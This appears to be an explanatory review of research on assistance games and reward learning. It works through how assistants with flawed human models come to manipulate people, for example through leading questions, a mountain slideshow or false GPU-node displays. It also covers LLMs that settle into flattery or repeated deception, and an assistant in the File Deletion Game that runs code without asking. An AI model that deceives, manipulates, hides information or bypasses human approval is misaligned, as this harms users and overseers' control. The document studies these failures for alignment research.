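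To apply the remedy, a designer chooses a fixed default policy and defines the goal as whatever the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy. The holiday assistant's default could be to ask the neutral question, in which case its goal would depend on how she would have answered it. The assistant could still ask the leading question, but it would treat her reply only as evidence of how she would have answered the neutral one, and the expected belief in A would return to 0.5.

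According to Everitt and colleagues, this approach avoids specifying a likelihood for answers the agent has influenced. The agent can instead learn from experience how people respond to it, and use this to predict how they would have responded under the default. This works if the causes of their responses are stable and learnable. The holiday assistant would need enough data from similar people on both kinds of question to predict one answer from the other.

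The remedy has several drawbacks. The designer has to settle a lot in advance, including a default that doesn't itself steer and exact definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent". Any error in the default stays in the goal. In the gridworld, the counterfactual agent would follow the mother even if she were wrong. Everitt and colleagues add that the calculation can take a lot of computation and that the agent may ignore a real correction. For example, if the assistant shows the person a brochure she would never have seen under the default, and she sincerely changes her mind, her new wish doesn't count.

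Making an agent fully uninfluenceable takes away one of the main ways people can fix a bad human model, which is to change how the agent learns. This drawback is the hardest to avoid. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". If a person can change how the agent learns, the agent can try to influence the change. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise, an agent that plans as if its present learning rule will stay in force. Such an agent has no reason to resist a change to the rule or to bring one about. If learning goes badly, the user can replace the rule with one that simply uses the current reward function, but only if somebody notices the problem.

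Another fix, purely algebraic, adds a correction to the reward after each action so that the expected conclusion stays constant. This makes any process unriggable, but not uninfluenceable, so the chess player's trick may still work. The fix can also create goals that nobody proposed. In one example, the corrected agent sometimes pursues 1.5 times the first reward minus 0.5 times the second, so it gains by making the second goal fail.

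Under either fix, the agent may still have an incentive to seek more information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an uninfluenceable agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

### Whether experience corrects the mistake

We might expect an assistant that serves many people to discover that its model is wrong. Suppose the holiday assistant that trusts pressure serves thousands of customers, half of whom want each trip, and keeps revising its estimate of that proportion. It asks everyone the leading question and hears "the Alps" 79.5% of the time, not the 50% it expected.

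The designer fixed the reliability of answers at 95%, so the assistant can only explain the surprise by changing its estimate of what customers want. If 82.8% of them wanted the Alps, answers that were 95% reliable would be "the Alps" exactly 79.5% of the time. The assistant adopts this estimate, which fits the data perfectly. It now scores the leading question at 8.52 and the neutral one at 8.28, so it keeps asking the leading question instead of the neutral one, which would expose the error if asked repeatedly. The assistant would expect to hear "the Alps" in response to 76% of neutral questions but would hear it in response to 50%.

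Economists call a resting point of this kind a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept Esponda and Pouzo introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). The agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it holds whichever of its possible beliefs best fit the data its behavior produces, where the best fit is the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the agent cannot hold the true belief, it can settle permanently on a false one.

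Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this idea to honesty. Their agent is not playing an assistance game, since it earns reward when a person approves of its reply. It can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Its model has a single number q, the chance that the user approves of agreement, and takes the chance that she approves of honesty to be 1 − q. The agent therefore cannot conceive of a user who likes both replies, or neither. The following cases, with invented approval rates, show what their theorem predicts:

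| Approval of honest replies | Approval of agreement | Agent with a correct model | Agent with the one-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Honest | Honest |
| 80% | 60% | Honest | Honest or agreeable, depending on its history |
| 40% | 30% | Honest | Switches back and forth |
| 40% | 60% | Agreeable | Agreeable |

In the second row, an agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that honesty would get only 40%. It never tries honesty, so it never learns that the figure is 80%. An agent that starts out honest infers that agreement would do worse, so it stays honest. An agent that has tried both comes to favor agreement once agreement makes up more than three quarters of its replies. In the third row, each kind of reply does badly enough that the agent infers the other would do better, so it doesn't settle on either.

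With a correct model of the user, honesty wins whenever users approve of honest replies more often than of agreement. The condition is stricter with the one-number model, where honesty is the only possible long-run outcome if and only if users approve of honest replies more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

A second model in the paper covers deception that risks discovery. The agent's reward is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and -100 for getting caught, so deception is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. The agent's behavior depends on the range of probabilities it can believe. If that range stops at 10%, the agent deceives forever, even if it gets caught every time, because it can never believe the risk is higher than 10%. If the range starts at 90%, it never deceives. If the range runs from 10% to 60% and the true risk is above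 45%, honesty is stable, but only because an honest agent collects no evidence about the risk. No evidence would contradict an optimistic belief either, and such a belief could lead the agent to deceive again.

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, by putting recent replies and rewards into the prompt. In the first test, the language models settled on honesty where the theory predicted it, varied widely when users approved of both replies, and switched most often when users approved of neither. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a simple habit of repeating a reply after approval and changing it after disapproval, so they don't establish that the language models held the one-number belief. In the second test, the system prompt gave each language model its range of beliefs about risk. Those told that the risk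 was tiny kept deceiving almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to get caught. This shows that an instruction can outweigh evidence in the prompt, but not that such beliefs arise in training.

In assistance games too, an assistant's behavior can hide the evidence against its wrong model. The holiday assistant that trusts answers given under pressure still gets stuck with its wrong model, even though its objective is the true reward. The assistant that predicts answers correctly but interprets them by a fixed rule does no better. Data from more customers improves its predictions but doesn't change how it interprets the answers, so it only becomes more certain of what it gains by steering them.

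An assistant could avoid this problem if it saw the true reward, as it does in the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study. After each round, the assistant observes how much reward the pair earned. It learns by trial and error which response to each human action yields the most reward, so it needs no model of the human. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The proof assumes that the person follows an algorithm of her own and that her preferences in every round are settled before play begins. If her preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they might when an assistant persuades her, the paper proves that there are fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn.

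An assistant that observed the true value of each holiday would soon find that its leading questions earned 5.75 on average, not the 8.52 it expected. With real customers, it would more likely see a rating instead. If the designer fed ratings into the same algorithm instead of the reward, the assistant would learn to maximize approval.

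## Conceptual arguments that behavior alone cannot reveal the right human model

In the holiday example, the designer wrote the human model and got it wrong. Having the assistant learn the model by watching people may not solve the problem, even if it learns to predict everything they do, because the same behavior fits many different accounts of what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Under some of those accounts, the assistant has a reason to manipulate her.

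### The slideshow

Stuart Armstrong's post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* adds a manipulative action, such as a trick, a drug or effective propaganda, to an assistance game. The assistant can take this action at the start, when nothing else it does matters. Whether it does so determines which of two rewards the person goes on to pursue, and the assistant knows her well enough to predict which one.

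Suppose that a trip to Berlin is worth 4 to a traveler and a trip to the Alps is worth nothing to her. Left alone, she asks for Berlin. If the assistant first shows her a slideshow of mountains, she asks for the Alps, just as someone who valued them at 10 would. What should an assistant that can predict both requests conclude about her?

The assistant could conclude that she is partly irrational, meaning that she wants Berlin throughout but the slideshow makes her pursue that goal badly. An assistant that accepts this has no reason to show her the slideshow, and would book Berlin even if someone else had shown her the slideshow.

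Or it could conclude that she is perfectly rational and has a compound reward, under which she wants Berlin if she hasn't seen the slideshow and the Alps if she has. The standard CIRL game can't express this because its reward depends only on the present state and actions, so no single θ fits her behavior. An assistant that adopts whatever goal she is now pursuing then has a riggable learning process. But if the designer lets rewards depend on the whole history, the compound reward becomes another possible value of θ, fixed before the game begins.

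An assistant that is sure of the compound reward expects a reward of 4 if it does nothing and 10 if it shows the slideshow, so it shows it. Its belief about θ never changes. Although in theory it is only learning a fact about her and its learning process is uninfluenceable, in practice it has chosen her goal for her, and she ends up with a holiday that is worth nothing to her.

The assistant can prefer the slideshow without being sure which account of her is right. If it books Berlin without the slideshow, it expects a reward of 4 under either account. If it shows the slideshow and books the Alps, it expects 10 times the probability it assigns to the compound reward. The slideshow therefore has the higher expected reward unless the assistant is at least 60% confident that she is partly irrational. Nothing she does will change that confidence, because both accounts predict the same behavior.

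Her behavior also doesn't show how much each part of the compound reward is worth. Armstrong points out that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which actions are best. She would act the same way if Berlin were worth 12, but in that case the assistant would leave the slideshow off. She never reveals how the two parts compare, because the assistant decides whether she sees the slideshow. The assistant's prior therefore determines whether it manipulates her. A designer could try to scale both parts equally, but the assistant would first have to recognize which rewards are compound, and Armstrong notes that any plain reward can be rewritten as a mixture of two compound ones.

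The traveler might protect herself by saying in advance, "Ignore what I ask for after a slideshow." Armstrong says this works only if she knows that manipulation is possible and can communicate her real preference.

### Whether a Bayesian assistant would do this

Armstrong had made a looser version of the argument in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), and other alignment researchers disputed it in the comments. Paul Christiano could not construct a Bayesian agent that would manipulate people in this way if their values were fixed before it acted, even if its model of them was wrong. As in the example of the coffee machine on the high shelf, an assistant has no reason to use influence it doesn't notice it has.

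Jessica Taylor reached the same result with an example in which an assistant could give a person heroin before the person says whether they like it. Taylor could reproduce the manipulation only when the assistant had the same flaw as the worst holiday assistant, which used one model to predict answers and another to interpret them. Taylor knew of nobody who had advocated such a design.

Armstrong replied that he meant a different case, in which the assistant believes that people like heroin if someone has forced it on them. This compound preference meets Christiano's conditions, since the values are fixed in advance and one consistent model both predicts and interprets behavior, but the assistant still manipulates people. Christiano's objection therefore holds only if the prior gives little weight to such preferences, and observing people won't reduce that weight.

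Asking the person afterwards may not expose the manipulation either. *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a person who values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. Watching a video about mountain climbing would make her value an open window at 4, while reading about local pollution would make her value a closed one at 3. The assistant suggests the video, and she opens the window and endorses the result. Under a model in which people never make mistakes, this does not count as manipulation.

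### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about a person described by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what she wants into what she does, and it contains all her biases and mistakes. In an assistance game, the human model serves as the planner. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the assistant already knows π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

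Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. If a person makes coffee every morning, for example, all these accounts fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Always takes the best option | Make coffee |
| Anything but coffee | Always takes the worst option | Make tea |
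| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing helps or harms her |
| To do exactly what she does | Always takes the best option | Leave her to it |
| Coffee on workdays and tea on days off | Well, except that she makes coffee on days off out of habit | Suggest tea on days off |

A perfectly rational coffee lover and a perfectly anti-rational coffee hater behave identically in every situation, but what helps one harms the other. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, so it doesn't show how well an assistant with sensible assumptions would do.

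When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces π, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The "fixed habit" account needs only π and a few extra instructions, so it is close to this minimum. The account on which she wants to do exactly what she does is about as simple. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns any account into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from what she hates.

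These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen account the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the account people would consider sensible is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much seeing an irrelevant number changes what a person would pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. It also has to settle questions people disagree about. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior.

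*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that make the same predictions. It makes no practical difference which theory a physicist uses. But an assistant acts on what it thinks the person wants. If it gives equal probability to a reward function and its exact opposite, every action, including honest answers and lies, has an expected reward of zero, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either honesty or deception.

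Evidence other than behavior might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he will probably win because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but examining her reasoning would show whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner. Someone would still have to work out which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that also requires assumptions.

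### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann leave room for a solution. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. People must therefore share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and people could not have learned them from observation alone. A designer could give an assistant similar assumptions.

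Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned the planner, on the assumption that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. One version of the method also received the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 examples. Another started from a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behavior. The researchers then measured how much true reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

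| Model of the simulated people | Share of maximum reward, averaged over all types | Accuracy in predicting a perfectly rational person's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned, with known rewards for most examples | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% | 72.4% |

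The last row illustrates the impossibility result. Without either aid, the network predicted behavior best but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Assuming only that people are roughly rational raised the share of reward recovered from 2.6% to 86.4%. The approach still lost some reward because the network was an imperfect planner. For a perfectly rational person, an exact model of her planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network with known rewards.

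The assumptions that work here could make manipulation worse. If the traveler plans the same way before and after the slideshow, her behavior must have changed because what she wants changed, as it does under the compound reward. The assumption that she is close to rational supports the same conclusion, because under the compound reward she makes no mistakes. Both assumptions are sensible when nobody is manipulating her, but they fail when the assistant impairs her judgment.

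Known rewards are more promising. In an interview with Shah, Filan described obtaining them by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who wants the prize. A designer could run such experiments with an adviser who sometimes misleads people, and the network could then learn that misled people choose badly. But this would cover only the kinds of manipulation somebody had thought to test, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases on different tasks.

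Shah himself told Filan that he was not convinced the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. He expected an assistant to read, ask questions and check its plans with the user. It would get much less than a fifth of its information from watching people do the task. He has since argued that what people say will rule out gross errors, such as concluding that they want terrible things. Nobody can trust everything people say, but he finds it plausible that a lot of work on the model linking what people want to what is observed would lead to acceptable outcomes.

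Strictly speaking, talking is also behavior, so the theorem covers it. An anti-rational person would say that she loves the coffee she hates. But the mild assumption that people mostly mean what they say rules her out. Shah's reply therefore works well against the wildest alternative models of the human, but it helps less with honesty, where small errors matter. The holiday assistant that trusted answers given under pressure made no gross mistake about what people want, and it still preferred the leading question. The assumption also holds for the traveler who asks for the Alps after seeing the slideshow, since she means what she says.

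### A person who does not know what she wants

A commenter on *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considered these failings minor, and asked how anyone could expect an AI to work out what a person wants if she is irrational or can't work it out herself. The commenter thought that perhaps no other scheme would do better.

Chan and colleagues show that a robot can sometimes help such a person, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for it to do so. In their game, she chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards she doesn't know at first. She learns from the rewards she receives, while the robot sees only her choices. A person who does better alone doesn't always do better with the robot, because the robot's help depends on how well it can infer from her choices the rewards she has seen. Her ignorance therefore need not prevent the robot from helping, provided that there is a fixed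 reward for her to discover and that the robot knows how she learns.

Even when no method can identify what a person wants, the comment doesn't justify the claim about deception. An assistant that doesn't know which trip she would prefer could say so and leave the slideshow off. It might fail to help her, but it wouldn't be changing what she asks for.

### If there is no single reward to find

Some critics deny that a person has a true θ at all, which the arguments so far have assumed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people are not noisily rational, that utility functions cannot represent their values, and that their preferences depend on context and change over time. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise rejects the idea that each person's preferences come from a single utility function. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies the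 objection directly to assistance games. He argues that assuming a person has a utility function is itself a normative commitment, and a false one if the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A system that kept several separate objectives would still have to weigh them somehow when it acted.

Berlin's view is influential but disputed, and on its own it weakens the no-deception argument only for some lies. A lie that makes things worse by every one of a person's values is a bad choice however the assistant weighs them. But some lies, such as comforting falsehoods, serve one value at the expense of another. If no weighting is correct, "the true reward" doesn't settle whether to tell such a lie, and the assistant's honesty depends on a weighting that somebody else chose.

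The damage is greater if the assistant can change what people want. A second commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that CIRL lacks a hidden state of mind that the assistant's actions could alter. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that includes such a state. Russell and Anca Dragan co-wrote both this paper and the CIRL paper. In the 2024 model, θ covers everything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, and can change at every step.

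In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. His natural self rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at 100. Over three steps, the ratings that Bob gives at the time add up to 100. What the system should do depends on which Bob's evaluation counts:

| Whose evaluation counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Always shows him conspiracy theories, if there are more than two steps |
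| Bob's at the end | Shows them even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts as his natural self, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Does nothing |

If the theories are false, the first two rules reward deception, because the system gains by giving Bob false beliefs. This can happen even if its model of Bob is correct. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every version of Bob's reward function and how its actions change that function. They compare eight such rules and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

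A designer can keep the no-deception argument by counting only Bob's initial preferences, as CIRL does when it draws θ once at the start. But the system may then resist changes of mind that Bob would have good reason to make, and it may still change him. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even after he comes to hate it.

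A defender of assistance games could reply that θ can represent any of this if it lets what people want depend on context and on their entire history. But a θ that rich also includes the compound reward, under which the traveler wants the Alps because the assistant showed her the slideshow.

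## Theorems and simulations on hiding information from the person

Even if an assistant models a person correctly and her wants never change, it can have a reason to hide things from her just because the two of them see different parts of the world. Emmons and colleagues prove this with theorems and small examples. In the examples, the assistant makes no mistake about the person and hides things for her benefit. But the benefit depends on details of how she makes decisions, so an assistant that gets those details wrong can harm her by hiding things.

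### Games in which each player sees part of the world

In CIRL, both players see the whole state. A partially observable assistance game gives each player a separate set of possible observations and adds a rule,

O(o_H, o_R | s′, a_H, a_R),

for the probability that the person observes o_H and the assistant observes o_R after their actions lead to state s′. Each player's policy can depend only on what that player has seen and done so far. The person still knows θ and the assistant doesn't, but the assistant may now know things that she doesn't, such as what a log file contains.

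Most of the theorems are about optimal policy pairs, meaning a π_H and a π_R that together earn the highest possible expected reward. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the person acts as if she knows exactly how the assistant behaves. No algorithm can find these pairs efficiently in every game (the problem is NEXP-hard). The theorems therefore describe ideal players, and a trained assistant may perform much worse.

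The definition of interference compares how informative signals are about the state. Signal X is at most as informative as signal Y if someone who sees only Y could generate X from it, using randomness if necessary. An action interferes if an otherwise equivalent action would give the person a strictly more informative signal, whatever she does. Because the definition concerns how much she could infer rather than whether the display is true, it covers false displays as well as blank ones.

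Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of interference has some odd results. If the person already knows which version of Linux she has, stopping her from seeing it again can count as interference. But if no action would show her both the version and something new and useful, showing her only the version doesn't count, because neither signal can be generated from the other. None of their examples depends on such cases.

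### When the assistant never needs to interfere

Suppose an assistant has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine that keeps no logs. The installation works half the time. The assistant can install it without logging or turn logging on first. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment gives −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will reveal a failure half the time. RLHF can instead give the assistant an incentive to hide failures.

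This example is a case of a general theorem. If the person's observations determine everything the assistant observes, then the assistant has no private information, and the game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never interferes.

To prove this, Emmons and colleagues start from an optimal pair in which the assistant sometimes interferes. They replace each interfering action with its more informative alternative and let the person blur the signal herself before she acts on it. She behaves exactly as before, so the pair earns the same reward. This requires her to know when the assistant would have interfered, which she can work out because she has seen everything it has seen and neither player needs to randomize. If the assistant has private information, whether it hides things may depend on that information, so she can't always tell when it would have interfered.

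If the assistant can send her messages large enough to hold everything it has observed, there is again an optimal pair without interference. The theorem doesn't rule out other optimal pairs in which the assistant does interfere.

Even without such a channel, the assistant never needs a policy that interferes when judged as a whole. Judging a whole policy can give a different answer from judging its actions one at a time. Suppose a display shows the person a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold outside, and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An assistant with better information about the weather overwrites this number with its own estimate of the temperature. Each overwrite counts as interference, because it replaces an informative display with a fixed number. But if the person knows the assistant's policy, she can learn more about the weather from the assistant's number than from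 the original display.

Emmons and colleagues prove that every game has an optimal pair whose assistant policy doesn't interfere in this broader sense. At each step, they choose the optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain about the state, measured by entropy. No available policy is more informative, because a more informative one would have left her even less uncertain.

They present this result as an extension of a classic theorem about single decision-makers, that free information never lowers the best result a person can achieve. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) derives a related theorem from work by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya. The theorem compares games that differ only in what the two players observe. One arrangement of observations is at least as good as another under optimal play, whatever the payoffs, if and only if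 it is more informative. An arrangement is more informative than another if it can be turned into the other by adding noise to each player's observations separately, though the noise may depend on a shared coin toss. The theorem excludes noise that mixes the two players' observations, because the person could then learn something that only the assistant had seen.

Both theorems describe what players can achieve if they use information perfectly. They don't imply that an optimal assistant will always take the action that reveals the most to the person.

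### Hiding options to pass on what the assistant knows

In another example, the person asks her computer which of ten versions of CUDA she can install. Some versions are available, and some of those are compatible with her other software. She can see which are available, and the assistant can see which are compatible. The assistant can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list before she reads it. She earns 1 if she installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

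If the assistant removes nothing, she has to guess. Emmons and colleagues assume that every combination with at least one working version is equally likely, so her guess has a 53% chance of success. If the assistant removes all the incompatible versions, anything she picks from the list will work, even if she takes the list at face value and doesn't know about the filter. Every optimal pair of policies in this game includes interfering actions, although the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

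Private information also weakens the result that an uncertain assistant will let a rational person switch it off. In Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game, a person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and an assistant has written code that works on only one of them. All four combinations are equally likely. Only she knows the operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code is for. Running the code is worth:

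| Her operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before it runs the code, her best policy is to refuse when the version is 1.0 and agree when it is 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The optimal pair of policies earns 1.75 by having the assistant run code for 1.0 without asking and ask only about code for 2.0. The assistant then bypasses her half the time, although she is perfectly rational and shares its goal. If it could tell her which kind of code it had written, she could make every decision herself and they would earn 2.

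Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to the person in optimal play if its observations add nothing to hers. When its observations do add something, more openness doesn't reliably lead to more deference. They give cases in which the optimal assistant defers less often after the person receives better information or the two gain a limited way to communicate.

### A disguised choice in place of a question

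An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose she is choosing one of two computers, or nodes, in a cluster. Some nodes are built for work on graphics chips (GPUs) and others for ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPU nodes contain either AMD or Intel processors. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant doesn't know either preference. Later it will choose a node for her, and that choice earns 10 if the node is the type she prefers and nothing otherwise.

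Today, both nodes are CPU nodes. If she sees this, she picks her preferred processor and earns 1, but reveals nothing about GPU versus CPU. The assistant could instead make one of the nodes look like a GPU node and see which she picks. If it thinks each preference is equally likely, the two options compare as follows:

- With the true display, she earns 1 now and the assistant has an even chance of earning 10 later, for a total of 6.
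- With the false display, she has an even chance of getting her preferred processor now and the assistant is sure to earn 10 later, for a total of 10.5.

The assistant does more than withhold information, since it shows her a GPU node that doesn't exist. It also steers her by changing what she does so that it can learn about θ. The assistant has no private information here, and its policy as a whole interferes.

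This is consistent with the theorems because they assume that the person plays optimally, and here she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues call her behavior naive because she takes whatever earns her the most immediately when her choice can't affect the state. A person who played optimally could use the two CPU nodes as a code, taking the left one to signal "GPU" and the right one to signal "CPU". This would also earn 10.5, without a false display. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible because the two players would have to agree on it in advance and she would have to ignore which processor she prefers. They prove that if the two can send each other messages freely, some optimal pair of policies needs neither a code nor interference.

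The assistant could simply ask the person, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants with many decisions to make, whose constant questions would burden her. In this example, asking would give a payoff of 11 minus the burden of the question, so the false display is better only if that burden is more than 0.5. An assistant that overestimates how much she dislikes questions will deceive her when she would rather have answered one.

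### Making a decision easier for someone who makes mistakes

The last incentive comes from human error. A person wants to run a command with one of two settings. The better setting is worth 7 or 1, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth nothing. The assistant can show her either the full manual page, which shows which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting. Showing the summary is interference, because she could have worked out the summary's contents from the full page.

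A perfectly rational person would earn 4 on average with either document. A Boltzmann-rational person is more likely to choose correctly when the difference in value is larger. With the summary, she treats every choice as one between 4 and 0. With the full page, she learns half the time that only 1 is at stake, and in those cases she makes more mistakes.

| Her β | Right choice with the page, if 7 is at stake | Right choice with the page, if 1 is at stake | Right choice with the summary | Average reward, page | Average reward, summary |
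|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89% | 57% | 77% | 3.41 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 73% | 98% | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 3.94 | 4.00 |

At β = 1, the summary makes her much more accurate on small decisions and only slightly less accurate on large ones, so it helps her. At β = 0.3, it lowers her accuracy by 12 percentage points when 7 is at stake, which outweighs the gain when 1 is at stake. Emmons and colleagues calculate that the summary is better if and only if β is above about 0.774.

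The reason is the shape of a curve. A choice between d and 0 is worth

d / (1 + exp(−βd))

to a Boltzmann-rational person. The summary gives her the average value of d, while the full page gives her values on either side of it. The curve bends upward when βd is below about 2.4, where spreading the values out raises the average reward, and downward above that point, where spreading them out lowers it.

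Emmons and colleagues find that, in decisions of this kind, hiding information can help more rational people but not the least rational, which is the opposite of what we might expect. Extra information never makes a person worse off if β is small enough. When β is large enough, it always helps to hide information that concerns only how much better the best option is, and not which option is best, though the gain shrinks toward zero as β grows further. They also prove that for every β there is some game in which the assistant has to interfere, because multiplying all the rewards by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by it.

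Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a manual page is more complicated and so easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include this. In their model, the person understands the page perfectly but makes mistakes because she learns from it that little is at stake. Whether a real assistant should prefer summaries depends on whether people actually get careless in this way, which Emmons and colleagues assume.

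### What a wrong β does

In all of these examples the assistant's model is correct. Now suppose the person's β is 0.3 but the assistant assumes it is 1. The assistant expects her to earn 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the full page, so it withholds the page. She actually earns 3.07 with the summary and would have earned 3.41 with the full page, a loss of 0.33 (calculated before rounding). The assistant shares her goal and withholds the page only because it thinks she is better off without it.

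The opposite mistake does less harm. If the assistant assumes β is 0.3 when it is 1, it shows her the full page and she loses only 0.07. An assistant unsure which of the two values is right should therefore withhold the page only if it is more than 83% confident that β = 1. If its designer gives it a single fixed value, it can't be cautious in this way.

A mistake about how much she cares has the same effect as a mistake about β. If the assistant correctly assumes β is 1, but the settings matter to her only 30% as much as it thinks, it will again withhold a page that would have helped her.

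The assistant could correct the error from experience in this game, because it knows which setting is better. It expects her to choose the worse setting 2% of the time after reading the summary, and would see her do so 23% of the time. If the designer lets it revise β, it will soon start showing her the page. But if it is also unsure what she wants, it could conclude from the same choices that she sometimes prefers the other setting.

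Economists have studied a related problem in which the sender has aims of its own. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2022) consider a sender who decides what to reveal to a Boltzmann-rational receiver with two possible actions, without knowing her β. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, as with a shop that wants a sale, a policy designed for a perfectly rational receiver earns at least half of what the sender could have earned by knowing β. If the payoff also depends on the state of the world, no policy guarantees any fixed fraction of that amount.

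An assistant's payoff does depend on the state, but the negative result doesn't carry over directly. Feng and colleagues assume that the sender always prefers the same action from the receiver, whereas an assistant prefers whichever action is best for the person. In the manual-page example, an assistant that knows nothing about β can safely show the full page, which earns at least 97% of what the better document would earn, whatever β is. Always showing the summary can lose more than 10%.

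### The product-choice simulation

Emmons and colleagues also simulate a game in which hiding something has both a benefit and a drawback. A person chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. She sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of only some products. It can hide a fixed number of products from her, and she then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice from the rest, based on the quality she can see. The assistant does best to hide the products that score lowest on the quality it sees, counting any score it can't see as 0.5.

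They estimated the average reward from 30,000 trials in each setting. With two private observations for the assistant, they varied β from 0.01 to 100. With a perfectly rational person, they varied the number of private observations from none to five. The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly:

| Products hidden | Random choice, assistant sees 2 | Perfect choice, assistant sees 0 | Perfect choice, assistant sees 2 | Perfect choice, assistant sees 5 |
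|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The simulation shows the same pattern. When the assistant has no private observations, every product it hides lowers the reward. When it has more, it does better to hide more products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also means losing what only the person knew about it. When her choices are nearly random, the assistant does best to hide four products and so make the choice itself, even though it observes less than she does.

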